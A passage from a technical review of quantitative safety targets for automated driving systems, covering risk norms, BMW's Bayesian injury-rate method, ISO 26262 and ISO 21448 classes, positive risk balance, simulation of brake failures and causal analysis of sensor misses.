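The limits on injuries are met, but the limit on deaths is exceeded. The company could reduce the faster collisions with pedestrians and cyclists from 60 to 20, which gives 4 + 5 = 9 deaths. The corresponding safety goal would be to keep such collisions below 20 per billion hours. Alternatively, it could reduce those collisions only to 40 and cut the rear-end collisions from 500 to 100, which gives 8 + 1 = 9 deaths. Both solutions satisfy the norm, although pedestrians and cyclists account for four of the nine deaths in the first and eight in the second.

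Warg and colleagues say that society would hardly accept a set of goals in which all the permitted deaths were those of children, even if the total were low. The calculations can't rule out such a set, so someone has to judge separately how the permitted deaths are distributed.

The main advantage is that the list of safety goals can be complete by definition. Engineers can sort every conceivable collision by object type and impact speed, with a category for everything else, even though they can't list every situation. Incidents in which the ADS causes other vehicles to collide are harder to define.

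The limit also applies regardless of what causes an incident. A corrupted distance value and a radar echo from a steel bridge both count towards the 500 rear-end collisions, whereas ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 treat them separately. Ordinary arithmetic replaces the rules for passing an ASIL down to components. Under those rules, thousands of software elements could each have ASIL A and together still count as ASIL A.

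Completeness at the top doesn't make the vehicle safe. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still have to analyse scenarios when they design it. They argue that an ADS needs no separate analysis of its intended function, because its specification can be to drive safely from A to B. But this postpones the difficult choices. Someone must later decide, for example, what the car should do when a blinded camera cannot confirm a radar echo.

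The frequencies are also hard to prove. A test fleet would need to drive about 150 million hours without a collision to show with 95% confidence that one occurs fewer than 20 times in a billion hours. Warg and colleagues keep the development practices of ISO 26262 as evidence for software faults, which have no comparable failure rate. They expect some people to object to a company writing down how many deaths it will allow, but reply that existing standards contain the same decision in a less visible form.

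### Slowing down to stay within the norm

Later work uses the norm to decide how fast an ADS may drive. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, give limits on how often the car may hit a pedestrian, based on Swedish injury data and an estimate of hours driven. They assume that a pedestrian appears in front of the car once in 1,000 hours on an urban road at 50 km/h and once in 10 million hours on a highway at 100 km/h. Dividing these times by the limits gives the share of encounters that may end in a collision.

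| Impact speed | Minimum average time between impacts | Permitted share, urban road | Permitted share, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 | No limit |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours | 1 in 1,000 | No limit |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours | 1 in 10,000 | No limit |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Over 40 km/h | 1 billion hours | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |

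Engineers simulate how well the car can brake for a pedestrian from each speed. If it would hit one in 100,000 pedestrians at over 40 km/h on the urban road, such impacts would occur once every 100 million hours. That is ten times too often, so the car must drive more slowly there. This approach is called precautionary safety.

The last column shows a weakness of per-hour limits. A vehicle can meet such a limit even if the risk of a severe impact for someone who steps out of a broken-down car on a highway is 10,000 times that of a pedestrian in town, because such encounters are so rare that they barely affect the average.

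Krook and colleagues use mathematical proof to check that the requirements for the car's sensing, planning and control together prevent a collision. They then give each assumption in the proof an allowed failure rate, and the combined rates must stay within the norm.

*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes how to adapt driving to current conditions so that accidents, injuries and deaths stay within separate limits. In a simulated case, a pedestrian unexpectedly crosses the road while another vehicle follows the automated vehicle, so braking hard for the pedestrian risks a collision from behind. Considering several levels of injury made the simulated driving safer, but a simulation can't show whether its assumptions about pedestrian and driver behaviour are correct.

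### Fewer injuries than human drivers cause

Warg and colleagues do not specify what the limits should be. One common answer is a positive risk balance, meaning that the ADS must cause less harm than human drivers. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated vehicles. It also accepted risks that technology cannot avoid, as long as the balance is positive.

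BMW's version, described by Werling and colleagues, is

kₛ × λₓ,system < λₓ,human,

where λ is the number of events per hour and x is an injury level. The inequality must hold for light or worse injuries, for severe or worse injuries, and for deaths. The safety factor kₛ is greater than 1, so the system has to be better than human drivers by a margin.

To illustrate the calculation, Werling and colleagues assume 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving. The rate of severe or fatal injuries is then

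(140 + 10) / 10⁹ hours = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The table adds an invented safety factor of 2.

| Injury level | Human drivers, per billion hours | Limit for the system with kₛ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Light or worse | 900 | 450 |
| Severe or worse | 150 | 75 |
| Fatal | 10 | 5 |

How much safer than a human driver an automated driving system (ADS) should be is a matter of judgement. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate an ADS four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept it only if it were a hundred times as safe. Kalra and Groves argue for introducing the technology once it is even slightly safer than human drivers, because waiting would lead to more deaths.

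BMW leaves out collisions that other people cause through misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. The comparison with human drivers is fair only if the human figures leave out the same collisions. Koopman and Widen want developers to count both all crashes and those for which the ADS is to blame. Their example is a fleet of robotaxis that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The driver behind may be legally at fault every time, but the robotaxis' needless braking can cause the difference. Under BMW's wording, such crashes should still count, because an ADS can prevent them by not braking needlessly.

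### Choosing the human drivers

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces an industry definition that compares automated vehicles with an average human driver. That average includes old cars, drunk drivers, snow and dangerous country roads. Koopman and Widen contrast these conditions with those of a new automated car on empty city streets in good weather. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies by a factor of about five with the type of road alone, so a system that seems five times as safe could owe its whole advantage to the roads it uses.

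A narrower operational design domain can make the target stricter. If a company restricts its ADS to roads where people rarely crash, it has to compare the system with people driving on those roads.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions comparing an ADS with only unimpaired drivers. If impaired drivers accounted for 2% of the billion hours in BMW's example and 30 of the 150 severe or fatal injuries, the rate for other drivers would be about 122 per billion hours. With a safety factor close to 1, an ADS that causes 130 such injuries per billion hours would then pass the test against all drivers but fail it against sober and alert ones.

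Local data can reduce the mismatch. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that the robotaxi company Cruise compared its first million miles with more than 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Both groups did similar work in the same city, but the review still finds gaps in efforts to compare automated and human driving on equal terms.

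To find out whether the ADS itself improves safety, a company should compare it with people driving equally well-equipped cars. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that cause 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking. The same cars would be safer still with people driving and that braking left on. Koopman and Widen also cite an analysis by Goodall that estimated 11% more crashes with a driver assistance feature on than off, after adjustment.

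### Who bears the remaining risk

Total deaths can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose human drivers kill 12 people per billion hours, five of them pedestrians or cyclists. Both solutions in the worked example have a positive risk balance, with nine deaths each. But in the one that permits 40 of the faster collisions, eight of the nine are pedestrians or cyclists.

A European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommends that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before. Engineers could apply this rule by checking BMW's inequality for each group as well as for all road users together. The evidence would take longer to collect, because a small group such as wheelchair users has few accidents even when its risk is high. Somebody would also have to decide which groups to count.

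The average also gives little information about individual failures. In one of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, automated cars reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death occurs because a car drove through a stop sign. They argue that a good record does not earn a human driver a "coupon for one free homicide", and should not earn a computer driver one either. They regard a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient, and want developers to assess the risk of each dangerous behaviour too.

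Those who favour early introduction can reply that keeping such a car off the road would lead to more deaths than its mistakes do. This argument supports releasing an imperfect car, but it only weakly supports leaving a known fault in place. Suppose an ADS kills five people per billion hours instead of ten, and one of the five dies because the car brakes for steel bridges. If the manufacturer can mark the bridges on the car's map at little cost, the lower average death rate is no reason to leave them unmarked. The decision is harder if the only remedy is to make the car brake less readily everywhere, because it may then hit more broken-down lorries. Accepting the phantom braking is reasonable only if the manufacturer has compared the two risks and looked for a remedy that reduces both.

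## Can hazards be rated with measured probabilities instead of judged classes?

Engineers who build a car's braking software can make little use of a limit on deaths per billion hours until somebody divides it among the hazards. The classes of ISO 26262 are too coarse for this, since a single step can mean a factor of ten. ISO 21448 is coarser still. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* points out that engineers who follow that standard assign no ASIL. They select hazards to pursue by asking only whether severity and controllability are zero, ignoring exposure.

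BMW used probabilities instead of judged classes when it developed Personal Pilot L3, the traffic-jam system behind the framework that Werling and colleagues describe. The system drives on motorways at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. Werling and colleagues say they gave up some realism to make the numbers in their examples clear, so the figures below illustrate the method rather than describe the actual car.

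### From a scenario to an injury rate

The BMW team starts with pairs of scenarios and hazardous behaviours and ignores the causes. A software crash, a flipped bit and a misclassified object can all make the car brake unnecessarily, and at this stage that braking counts as one behaviour whatever caused it. The team also leaves out conditions that only make the behaviour more likely, which keeps the list of scenarios short. Rain, for example, may stop a sensor from detecting an obstacle, but in this first analysis it does not change what happens when the car hits the obstacle.

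A small Bayesian network then links the scenario, the behaviour, the collision and the injury. For a brief scenario that calls for a reaction, such as a car cutting in, the injury rate is

λ_injury = λ_s × p_b × p_c × p_i,

where

- λ_s is the number of times per hour that the scenario occurs,
- p_b is the probability of the hazardous behaviour in that scenario,
- p_c is the probability that the behaviour leads to a collision, and
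- p_i is the probability that the collision causes an injury of a given level.

Other situations last for a while, such as following a truck, and a failure at any moment can cause harm. The formula is then

λ_injury = p_s × λ_b × p_c × p_i,

where p_s is the share of driving time spent in the situation and λ_b is the rate of the hazardous behaviour per hour in it.

The two formulas help with a problem from section 2, where joining a motorway was rated E4 by frequency but E2 by share of time. The number of merges matters if the hazard is that the car fails to react to merging traffic, while the time spent merging matters if the hazard is a sudden steering error that could happen at any time.

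Engineers can also use the formulas to calculate how often a hazardous behaviour may occur. Suppose that an automated car has another vehicle beside it for 20% of the time, that half of all unwanted lane changes towards that vehicle end in a collision, and that 10% of these collisions cause a severe injury. If the limit for this hazard is one severe injury in a billion hours, the car may make an unwanted lane change to that side only once in 10 million hours. These numbers are invented, but Werling and colleagues describe a similar case, in which engineers drop automatic lane changes from the product because the permitted failure rate looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors.

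### A falling tree and a blocked lane

Engineers have three possible responses to a hazard. They can accept the risk as it is, require the car to avoid the hazardous behaviour, or drop the feature. To choose, they first calculate the injury rate as if the car never reacted.

| | Tree falls in front of the car | Vehicle partly blocks the lane |
|---|---|---|
| How often the scenario occurs | 6 times in a billion hours | Once in 50 hours |
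| Probability that the car fails to react | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| Probability of a collision | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of injury | 10% (severe) | 10% (fatal) |
| Resulting injury rate | 6 in 10 billion per hour | 2 in 1,000 per hour |

For the tree, Werling and colleagues assume one reported case on German motorways in ten years and double it to one every five years to be cautious. The car follows another vehicle at a safe distance, so a tree can hurt the car's occupants only by falling into the gap between the two. They combine this frequency with the number of motorway lanes, the size of the gap and the average speed in traffic jams to get the rate of 6 in a billion hours.

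The engineers accept this risk without any safety measure. Even if the true rate were ten times the estimate, it would be six severe injuries in a billion hours, or 4% of the 150 severe or fatal injuries that section 7 used for human drivers. ISO 26262 leads to the same decision, because such a rare scenario has exposure E0 and needs no ASIL. But BMW still has to count this risk towards the total. If the engineers accepted 250 risks of the original size, these alone would equal the human rate.

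In the second scenario, another vehicle has stopped between two lanes. The vehicle ahead steers around it, and the automated car suddenly has an obstacle in front of it. Without a reaction, the result would be one death every 500 hours, which is plainly unacceptable. Werling and colleagues set a limit for this hazard of one death in a billion hours. The permitted probability of failure is therefore

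p_b = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or 5 in 10 million encounters.

### Why the same hazard is only ASIL B

To comply with ISO 26262, the engineers must also convert their estimates into classes. Werling and colleagues arrive at E2, C3 and S3, which gives ASIL B, two levels below the strictest.

IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, ties its four safety integrity levels to numbers. In the table that Werling and colleagues reproduce, the strictest level covers failure probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per demand, and 5 in 10 million is twenty times stricter than the lower end of that range. However, the standard uses a rate per hour for demands that occur more than once a year. The permitted rate for the blocked lane is 0.02 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, on the border between the two strictest levels. By either measure, the target is much stricter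 than one would expect from an ASIL B rating.

The mismatch arises mainly because ASIL B determines how carefully developers must guard against faults, while the probability limits how often the car may fail to avoid the obstacle. Under ASIL B, for instance, developers must analyse the code of the unit that compares the sensors' votes and run tests that cover every line and every branch. In practice, most of the difficulty in meeting the probability limit comes from sensors that work as designed but detect the obstacle too late.

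A calculation for the hardware shows how both results can be reasonable. Suppose that faults that would prevent braking occur at 100 FIT, the ASIL B target from section 5, and that the car detects each one within a minute and stops using the function. The chance that an encounter with a blocked lane falls within such a minute is about 1.7 in a billion, 300 times below the limit. If each fault went unnoticed for five hours, the hardware faults alone would reach the limit. So ASIL B may be strict enough for hardware with good fault detection, but using it to decide how reliably the car must detect obstacles would set that requirement far too low.

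Part of the mismatch comes from how ISO 26262 defines exposure. A car whose owner uses the system for 400 hours a year meets about eight blocked lanes, which fits E2. At 700 hours a year, it meets more than one a month, which raises the exposure to E3 and the hazard to ASIL C. The risk per hour is the same in both cases. Werling and colleagues consider this inconsistent with a positive risk balance, which compares each hour of automated driving with an hour of human driving. A human driver would also have caused more accidents in the extra hours, which weakens the defence of ISO 26262 that a car in heavy use has more opportunities to injure someone.

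Engineers can also add up the limits for individual hazards, which they can't do with ASILs. In the BMW example, human drivers cause ten deaths in a billion hours, and ten hazards with the same limit as the blocked lane would together equal that rate. Werling and colleagues therefore propose that a future standard link each ASIL to a failure rate and let the acceptable risk be set separately, as IEC 61508 does.

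### Where the numbers come from

Exposure is the easiest term to measure, because modern cars can record what they encounter. For the blocked lane, engineers search data from customers' cars for vehicles standing between lanes. They need precise limits for the obstacle's speed and for how far it protrudes into the lane. Otherwise they might count slowly moving vehicles, or vehicles that block the whole lane and are easier to detect. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the same use of continuous driving data. It multiplies each scenario's exposure by the simulated crash probability and the consequences, then adds the results over all the conditions in which the car may drive. It reports that road authorities want results that experts can easily understand and that can be explained to politicians and the public.

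The probability of a collision, p_c, replaces controllability. If a driver supervises the car, trials with people, such as the steering tests in section 3, can provide this probability. In a Level 3 car, it depends instead on other road users and on physics. Werling and colleagues set p_c to 100% for the blocked lane because a stopped vehicle cannot get out of the way. In other scenarios, they use simple formulas or simulations and build on experience with driver assistance.

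This probability does not match the controllability class exactly. Werling and colleagues explain that under ISO 26262, the class may reflect only how people react. If a collision is unlikely for another reason, such as a lane wide enough for the car to pass, engineers have to include that reason in the scenario and may then lower the exposure instead.

BMW uses accident statistics and crash simulations to produce curves that give the probability of an injury for each change in a vehicle's velocity. A collision that kills one occupant in ten and one that kills one in two both fall in severity class S3, but on these curves their probabilities differ by a factor of five.

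### Simulating the failure of an emergency brake

Engineers can also use a simulator to choose ISO 26262 classes more consistently. In *A simulation-based methodology for aiding advanced driver assistance systems hazard analysis*, Sini and Violante (2020) tried this at the Politecnico di Torino with an automatic emergency brake. They switched the brake off without warning in twelve simulated scenarios taken from European and American test procedures, and the simulated driver never braked.

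A program then rated the severity and controllability of each crash. The relative speed at impact determined the severity, which was S0 below 21 km/h, S1 from 21, S2 from 26 and S3 from 36. The time from the start of the dangerous situation to the crash determined the controllability, which was C3 below three seconds, C2 from three to just under four, and C1 otherwise. Sini and Violante set the exposure to E4 by hand in every scenario.

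| Result | Number of scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| QM | 3 | Catching up with a slower car, impact at 21 km/h |
| ASIL A | 1 | Car 12 metres ahead brakes gently, impact at 22 km/h |
| ASIL B | 7 | Stationary car ahead, impact at 74 km/h |
| ASIL D | 1 | Car 12 metres ahead brakes hard, impact at 41 km/h |

Sini and Violante nevertheless gave the safety goal ASIL B. They set the ASIL D result aside because they regarded following at 12 metres as misuse of the system, and they suggested a warning sound to discourage it. Their reasoning is hard to accept because 12 metres at 50 km/h is a gap of about 0.9 seconds, and tailgating of this kind is easy to foresee. They had also rated the exposure of this scenario E4. By the rule in section 1, a safety goal takes the highest ASIL among its hazardous events, which here is D.

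The simulator returns the same classes each time, which removes one source of disagreement, but people still choose the scenarios, the exposure and the thresholds. Sini and Violante adapted their severity thresholds from rules that Khastgir and colleagues wrote for a driverless pod and did not test for correctness. An impact at 21 km/h is rated S1, while one at 20 km/h is rated S0 and so gets no ASIL. The controllability rule is based on how much time a driver has to respond, but Sini and Violante tested no drivers to find out how many would respond in that time. They also left out unwanted braking, so their results don't apply to the phantom braking example.

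### Measured rates for phantom braking

An annex of ISO 21448 contains an example close to the phantom braking. Betschinske and colleagues use it to show how exposure, controllability and severity can become probabilities. The starting point is that the function may brake without reason no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This is a cautious limit, because most unwanted braking does not end in a collision. Engineers can relax it by dividing by the probabilities of the intermediate steps:

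R = A / (P(E | B) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)).

Here A is the acceptable rate of harm and R is the acceptable rate of unwanted braking, B. P(E | B) is the probability that someone is in danger when the car brakes, for example because another car is close behind. P(C | E) is the probability that nobody then prevents the collision, and P(S | C) is the probability that the collision is severe enough to count as harm.

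Suppose human drivers cause one rear-end collision every 2 million kilometres, and every such collision counts, so the last probability is 100%. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets a limit, a test fleet must drive about three times the permitted distance between events without having one. The table applies this rule to three sets of invented assumptions.

| Assumption | Permitted unwanted braking | Test distance without any |
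|---|---|---|
| Every case ends in a collision | Once in 2 million km | 6 million km |
| A car is close behind in 20% of cases, and 25% of these end in a collision | Once in 100,000 km | 300,000 km |
| A car is close behind in 40% of cases, and 25% of these end in a collision | Once in 200,000 km | 600,000 km |

Two probabilities cut the test distance by a factor of twenty, so an error in either matters a great deal. The last two rows show how easily such an error can arise. Traffic statistics give the share of driving time with a car close behind, but the formula uses the share during unwanted braking. In section 6, a car was close behind on 20% of all road segments but on 40% of those with a metal bridge, where most of the unwanted braking happened. A team that used the general figure would permit twice as much unwanted braking as the limit on collisions allows.

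Betschinske and colleagues add that the formula assumes a chain in which each step depends only on the one before, and that it ignores the uncertainty of the individual probabilities. BMW's injury-rate formula has a similar weakness. When one condition affects several terms, Werling and colleagues choose cautious values, divide the scenario into smaller ones, or build a more detailed network. A detailed network gives a better estimate, but its terms may no longer correspond to E, C and S, so engineers can't read an ASIL from it directly.

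### Simulating the whole reaction

BMW builds such a detailed network for each dangerous scenario. The network for the blocked lane includes the car's speed and braking error, the obstacle's position, angle and weight, and the distance at which each of the three sensors detects the obstacle. Some of these variables depend on one another. In the example data, obstacles further to one side tend to protrude further into the lane, so the engineers estimate the two together.

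A program then draws random values for all the variables and calculates the outcome of one encounter. Suppose that the car is travelling at 60 km/h and that its sensors detect the obstacle at 15, 24 and 40 metres. At least two sensors must agree before the car brakes, so the middle distance of 24 metres counts. The brakes take half a second to respond, which leaves 15.7 metres. With the deceleration of 7 metres per second squared that Werling and colleagues use, the impact speed is

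v = √(v₀² − 2ad) = √(16.7² − 2 × 7 × 15.7) ≈ 7.6 metres per second,

or about 28 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car would have stopped in time. A fault tree with only "detected" and "not detected" would treat the late detection as a complete failure, although the braking more than halved the speed of the impact.

The program uses the impact speed and the weights of both vehicles to calculate each vehicle's change in velocity and the probability that at least one person suffers a severe injury. It then averages the results over 100,000 encounters. In the example, this gives 5.6 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1,120 in a billion hours, more than seven times the human rate of 150 for all scenarios combined.

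The first design therefore fails, and the engineers use sensitivity analysis to decide what to change. In a local analysis, they change one setting slightly, such as a threshold, and measure the effect on the risk. A global analysis covers the full range of every uncertain variable and can also reveal combinations of values that are dangerous only together. Here the car's speed matters most, partly because detection distances tend to be shorter at higher speeds in the simulated encounters.

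Werling and colleagues use the speed limit relative to neighbouring traffic from section 6, which the engineers adjust until the risk fits the budget. The fleet data show that vehicles usually end up between lanes when the next lane is congested, so this limit slows the car only where the danger is high. Werling and colleagues reject two other remedies. Braking without waiting for repeated sensor readings would let the car react sooner, but it would also brake more often for objects that are not there. A lower maximum speed for the whole system would make it available too rarely.

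The scenarios can't be optimised one at a time, as the first of the rejected remedies shows. A blocked lane appears once in 50 hours, but a car that brakes more readily can brake wrongly at any moment of the drive. The scenarios also differ in importance, so a 10% reduction in the most dangerous one may prevent more injuries than a 90% reduction in a harmless one.

### Rare failures and old data

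The simulation result has a margin of error of about 20%, which reflects only the number of simulated encounters. It does not include possible errors in the sensor data, the injury curves or the estimate of one blocked lane in 50 hours. If blocked lanes were twice as common as estimated, the injury rate would double, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

Rare outcomes also take more computing to estimate. The budget of one death in a billion hours allows one death in 20 million encounters, so 100,000 random samples would usually contain none of the cases that matter. Werling and colleagues consider millions of samples feasible with a simple model of the car. If the simulation runs the actual driving software, they recommend sampling dangerous cases more often than they really occur and giving each one less weight in the average.

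Collecting enough evidence about the sensors is harder. To estimate a failure probability of 5 in 10 million directly, BMW would need about 2 million blocked lanes without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving. If the three sensors failed independently, about 2,450 blocked lanes without a miss by any sensor would be enough, according to the formulas in section 6. But a correlation of only 0.01 between the sensors' failures would make the true failure probability at least eight times the limit.

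In the example, the engineers re-enact the scenario 1,000 times on a test track and get the same numbers of misses as in section 6. Even with full independence, the resulting failure probability of about 1.1 in 100,000 is 22 times the limit. (The paper prints the three sensors' failure probabilities as roughly 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, but its own formula gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. The error matters, because a factor of ten for each sensor becomes a factor of a hundred for two that fail together.)

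Data from cars already on the road can fill only some of these gaps. They show how often lanes are blocked and how far the obstacles protrude, but most of these cars have older sensors, so the data cannot show how well the new ones work. BMW therefore needs a development fleet with the new sensors as well as the track tests. Even the data on blocked lanes may not transfer perfectly to the automated car, because exposure depends on how it drives (see section 7).

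Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to adjust probabilities from an earlier system for a new one. For emergency brakes, one proposal is to run old recordings through the new software. Engineers count wrong collision predictions, which are more common than wrong braking, and measure how often they lead to braking. But engineers must first show that the old recordings produce the same kinds of wrong predictions as the new sensors would. Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and found that none could replace it completely.

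### Software faults and the record on the road

The injury rates from the simulation cover the limits of the sensors and the controls, but not programming errors. Werling and colleagues state that there is no broadly accepted method for measuring software reliability statistically. They therefore follow the development practices that ISO 26262 prescribes for the relevant ASIL and assume, from experience, that the remaining errors are rare enough. The final figure is an estimate of the risk when the software works as specified, combined with a judgement that deviations add little risk. The choice of software development practices still depends on the ASIL, and so on the judged classes used to determine it.

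The system's record on the road could test this judgement, since an injury counts whatever its cause. Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating within the expected norms, but they give no figures. The record will also remain short. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW introduced the option in March 2024 for an extra 6,000 euros and planned to drop it with the April 2026 revision of the 7 Series. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) cites the high cost and the few situations in which drivers can use such a system. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) gives weak demand as the reason and says that development continues. None of the three articles mentions a safety problem.

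Suppose BMW sold 10,000 of these cars and each drove itself for 100 hours a year. In two years, they would accumulate 2 million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that their death rate is below the example's ten per billion hours would take about 300 million hours without a death. Even showing with the same confidence that their rate of injuries of any kind is below the example's human rate of 900 per billion hours would take 3.3 million hours without an injury.

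## How are sensor errors and unforeseen driving conditions brought into the model?

The simulations in section 8 include sensors that detect an obstacle too late, but engineers first had to decide which conditions to simulate. ISO 21448 describes how such conditions lead to harm. Researchers have since built networks that include these conditions as variables, and in one case they also searched test data for conditions the experts had overlooked.

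### From a condition to a hazard

In ISO 21448, a hazard is the end of a chain in which a triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes a functional insufficiency and the function then behaves hazardously. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a dissertation supported by the automotive supplier Bosch, compares this chain to the older one in which a fault leads to an error and then to a failure.

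In the steel bridge example from section 4, the dip in the road and the low sun are the triggering conditions. The radar's inability to measure height is a performance limitation, and the rule for a blinded camera is an insufficiency of specification. This rule may do no harm for years on roads without such bridges, and the bridge would be harmless if the rule were different.

ISO 21448 divides the scenarios a function may meet into four areas.

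| Area | Known to the engineers? | Hazardous? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Make it as large as possible |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Shrink it by improving the function |
| 3 | No | Yes | Shrink it by searching for scenarios |
| 4 | No | No | None, but the search will uncover many of these |

The bridge scenario starts in area 3. It moves to area 2 when somebody discovers the problem, and to area 1 once the function no longer brakes there. To prevent the braking, engineers can improve the system, for instance with a radar that measures height. They can also restrict the conditions in which the function may operate, or hand control to the driver.

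A scenario can be unknown because nobody has thought of the condition, because nobody knows how the function reacts to it, or because nobody has examined a particular combination of familiar conditions. The bridge scenario is of the third kind, since radar engineers know about bridges and camera engineers know about low sun, but nobody has examined the two together.

The standard recommends random testing to find unknown hazardous scenarios. Adee objects that it does not explain how to add a condition found in testing to the safety analysis. A fault tree drawn at the start of a project may therefore still omit bridges as a cause of braking, even after a test car has braked for one.

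### Triggering conditions in a fault tree

Engineers can add triggering conditions to a fault tree as basic events. Kramer and colleagues (2020) developed such a method in *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving*. According to Koopmann and colleagues, it extends fault tree analysis to trace hazards of systems at Level 3 and above to their causes, with a focus on triggering conditions. Gansch and colleagues object that a tree is too restrictive for this, because driving conditions influence one another.

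*Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025), a University of Ottawa thesis, tries to overcome this limit by converting the fault tree into a Bayesian network and adding the missing arrows. It studies a detector that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The tree's three branches are triggering conditions, functional insufficiencies, and failure modes such as a broken camera. In the network, weather and occlusion (one object hiding another) also have arrows to the event "failure to detect objects", and each has four states instead of two.

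The probabilities come from published work, expert judgement, and running the PointPillars detector on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Dai then sets the top event to "true" and calculates how the other probabilities change. The last column below follows from the two before it by Bayes' rule.

| Event | Probability beforehand | Probability given a detection failure | Failure rate with the event, relative to without it |
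|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.5% | 58.7% | 1.45 |
| Adverse weather | 37.8% | 45.8% | 1.39 |
| Limits of the software that combines the sensors | 18.0% | 23.9% | 1.43 |
| Failure to detect an object | 12.8% | 17.3% | 1.42 |

When detection fails in Dai's model, the probability that occlusion is present is 58.7%, and the probability that the weather condition is present is 45.8%. Dai describes these figures as contributions to detection failures, but occlusion is present about half the time overall. All four events raise the failure rate by roughly 40%, so occlusion and weather stand out mainly because they are common in the model.

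The failure rate is also implausible. In the fault tree, occlusion alone is enough to cause a detection failure. If the network keeps this rule, the detector must fail in 49.5/58.7 = 84% of all cases, too often for any usable product. A partly hidden car is harder to detect, but a detector doesn't always miss it. The study shows how to represent triggering conditions and faults in the same network, but a manufacturer cannot use its figures to decide which condition to work on first.

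### Correcting for a common cause

Even realistic figures for how often occlusion accompanies a failure are not enough to work out how many failures removing the occlusion would prevent. A network fitted to correlations describes the traffic its data came from. To predict the effect of changing one condition, engineers also need to know which of the other probabilities stay the same.

Each table of a causal network describes a separate mechanism, so engineers can replace one and keep the others. To calculate how fixing a variable X at a value x with the do-operator from section 6 would affect an outcome Y, engineers can use ordinary recordings and the formula

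P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over all values z of the other variables Z. These must block every path that links X and Y through a common cause, and they must not include any consequence of X. A common cause of this kind is a confounder.

Suppose that in dense traffic, vehicles hide one another more often and the detector misses more of the objects in plain view. The table shows 10,000 invented encounters.

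| Traffic | Object | Encounters | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Partly hidden | 2,000 | 200 (10%) |
| Dense | Fully visible | 2,000 | 80 (4%) |
| Light | Partly hidden | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| Light | Fully visible | 5,400 | 54 (1%) |

The detector misses 3.6% of all objects (364) and 1.8% of fully visible ones (134 out of 7,400). An engineer might conclude that mounting the sensor high enough to see over other cars would halve the misses.

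But the new position would not change the traffic, which is still dense in 40% of encounters. The miss rate with every object in view would therefore be

0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.2%,

a reduction of about 40% instead of half. The first estimate was too optimistic because 73% of the fully visible objects were in light traffic, compared with 60% of all objects.

Gansch and colleagues find the same effect in their invented data for two sensors. Comparing unoccluded objects with all objects suggests that removing occlusion would reduce the system's misses by a factor of 2.49, but modelling the removal as an intervention gives a factor of only 1.97. The first factor is larger because unoccluded objects in the data are also more often large and in light traffic, which makes them easier to detect.

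The same calculation works for pairs of conditions. The system misses an object about 32 times as often in dense traffic with heavy occlusion as in light traffic with no occlusion. Heavy occlusion alone raises the miss rate by a factor of about four, and dense traffic alone by a factor of almost ten.

Gansch and colleagues explain that pairs of conditions matter most when they impair both sensors, because the system rarely misses an object that one sensor still detects. However, a team that examined only such pairs would overlook the combination of dense traffic and a distant object, which acts almost entirely on one sensor but raises the system's miss rate by a factor of 23. That sensor misses 6.4% of distant objects in dense traffic, compared with 0.32% of close ones in light traffic.

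### Explaining why low friction is dangerous

Koopmann and colleagues apply causal networks to traffic as a whole rather than to a particular sensor. They study criticality, which is roughly the combined risk to everyone in a traffic situation. Engineers start with a factor that often accompanies dangerous situations and draw a graph of its causes and how it could lead to danger. They then ask whether the graph accounts for the factor, how much the factor raises criticality, how much of the measured criticality it explains, and how much a countermeasure would help.

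The main case is low friction between tyres and road, defined as a coefficient of 0.4 or less. At 0.4, a car can brake at no more than about 4 metres per second squared. The measure of criticality combines two ratios. One is the braking that the planned drive requires divided by the braking available, and the other is the equivalent ratio for sideways acceleration in a bend. If a car needs to brake at 3 metres per second squared and 4 is available, the ratio is 0.75. On ice, where only 1 is available, the ratio is 3 and the car cannot follow its planned path.

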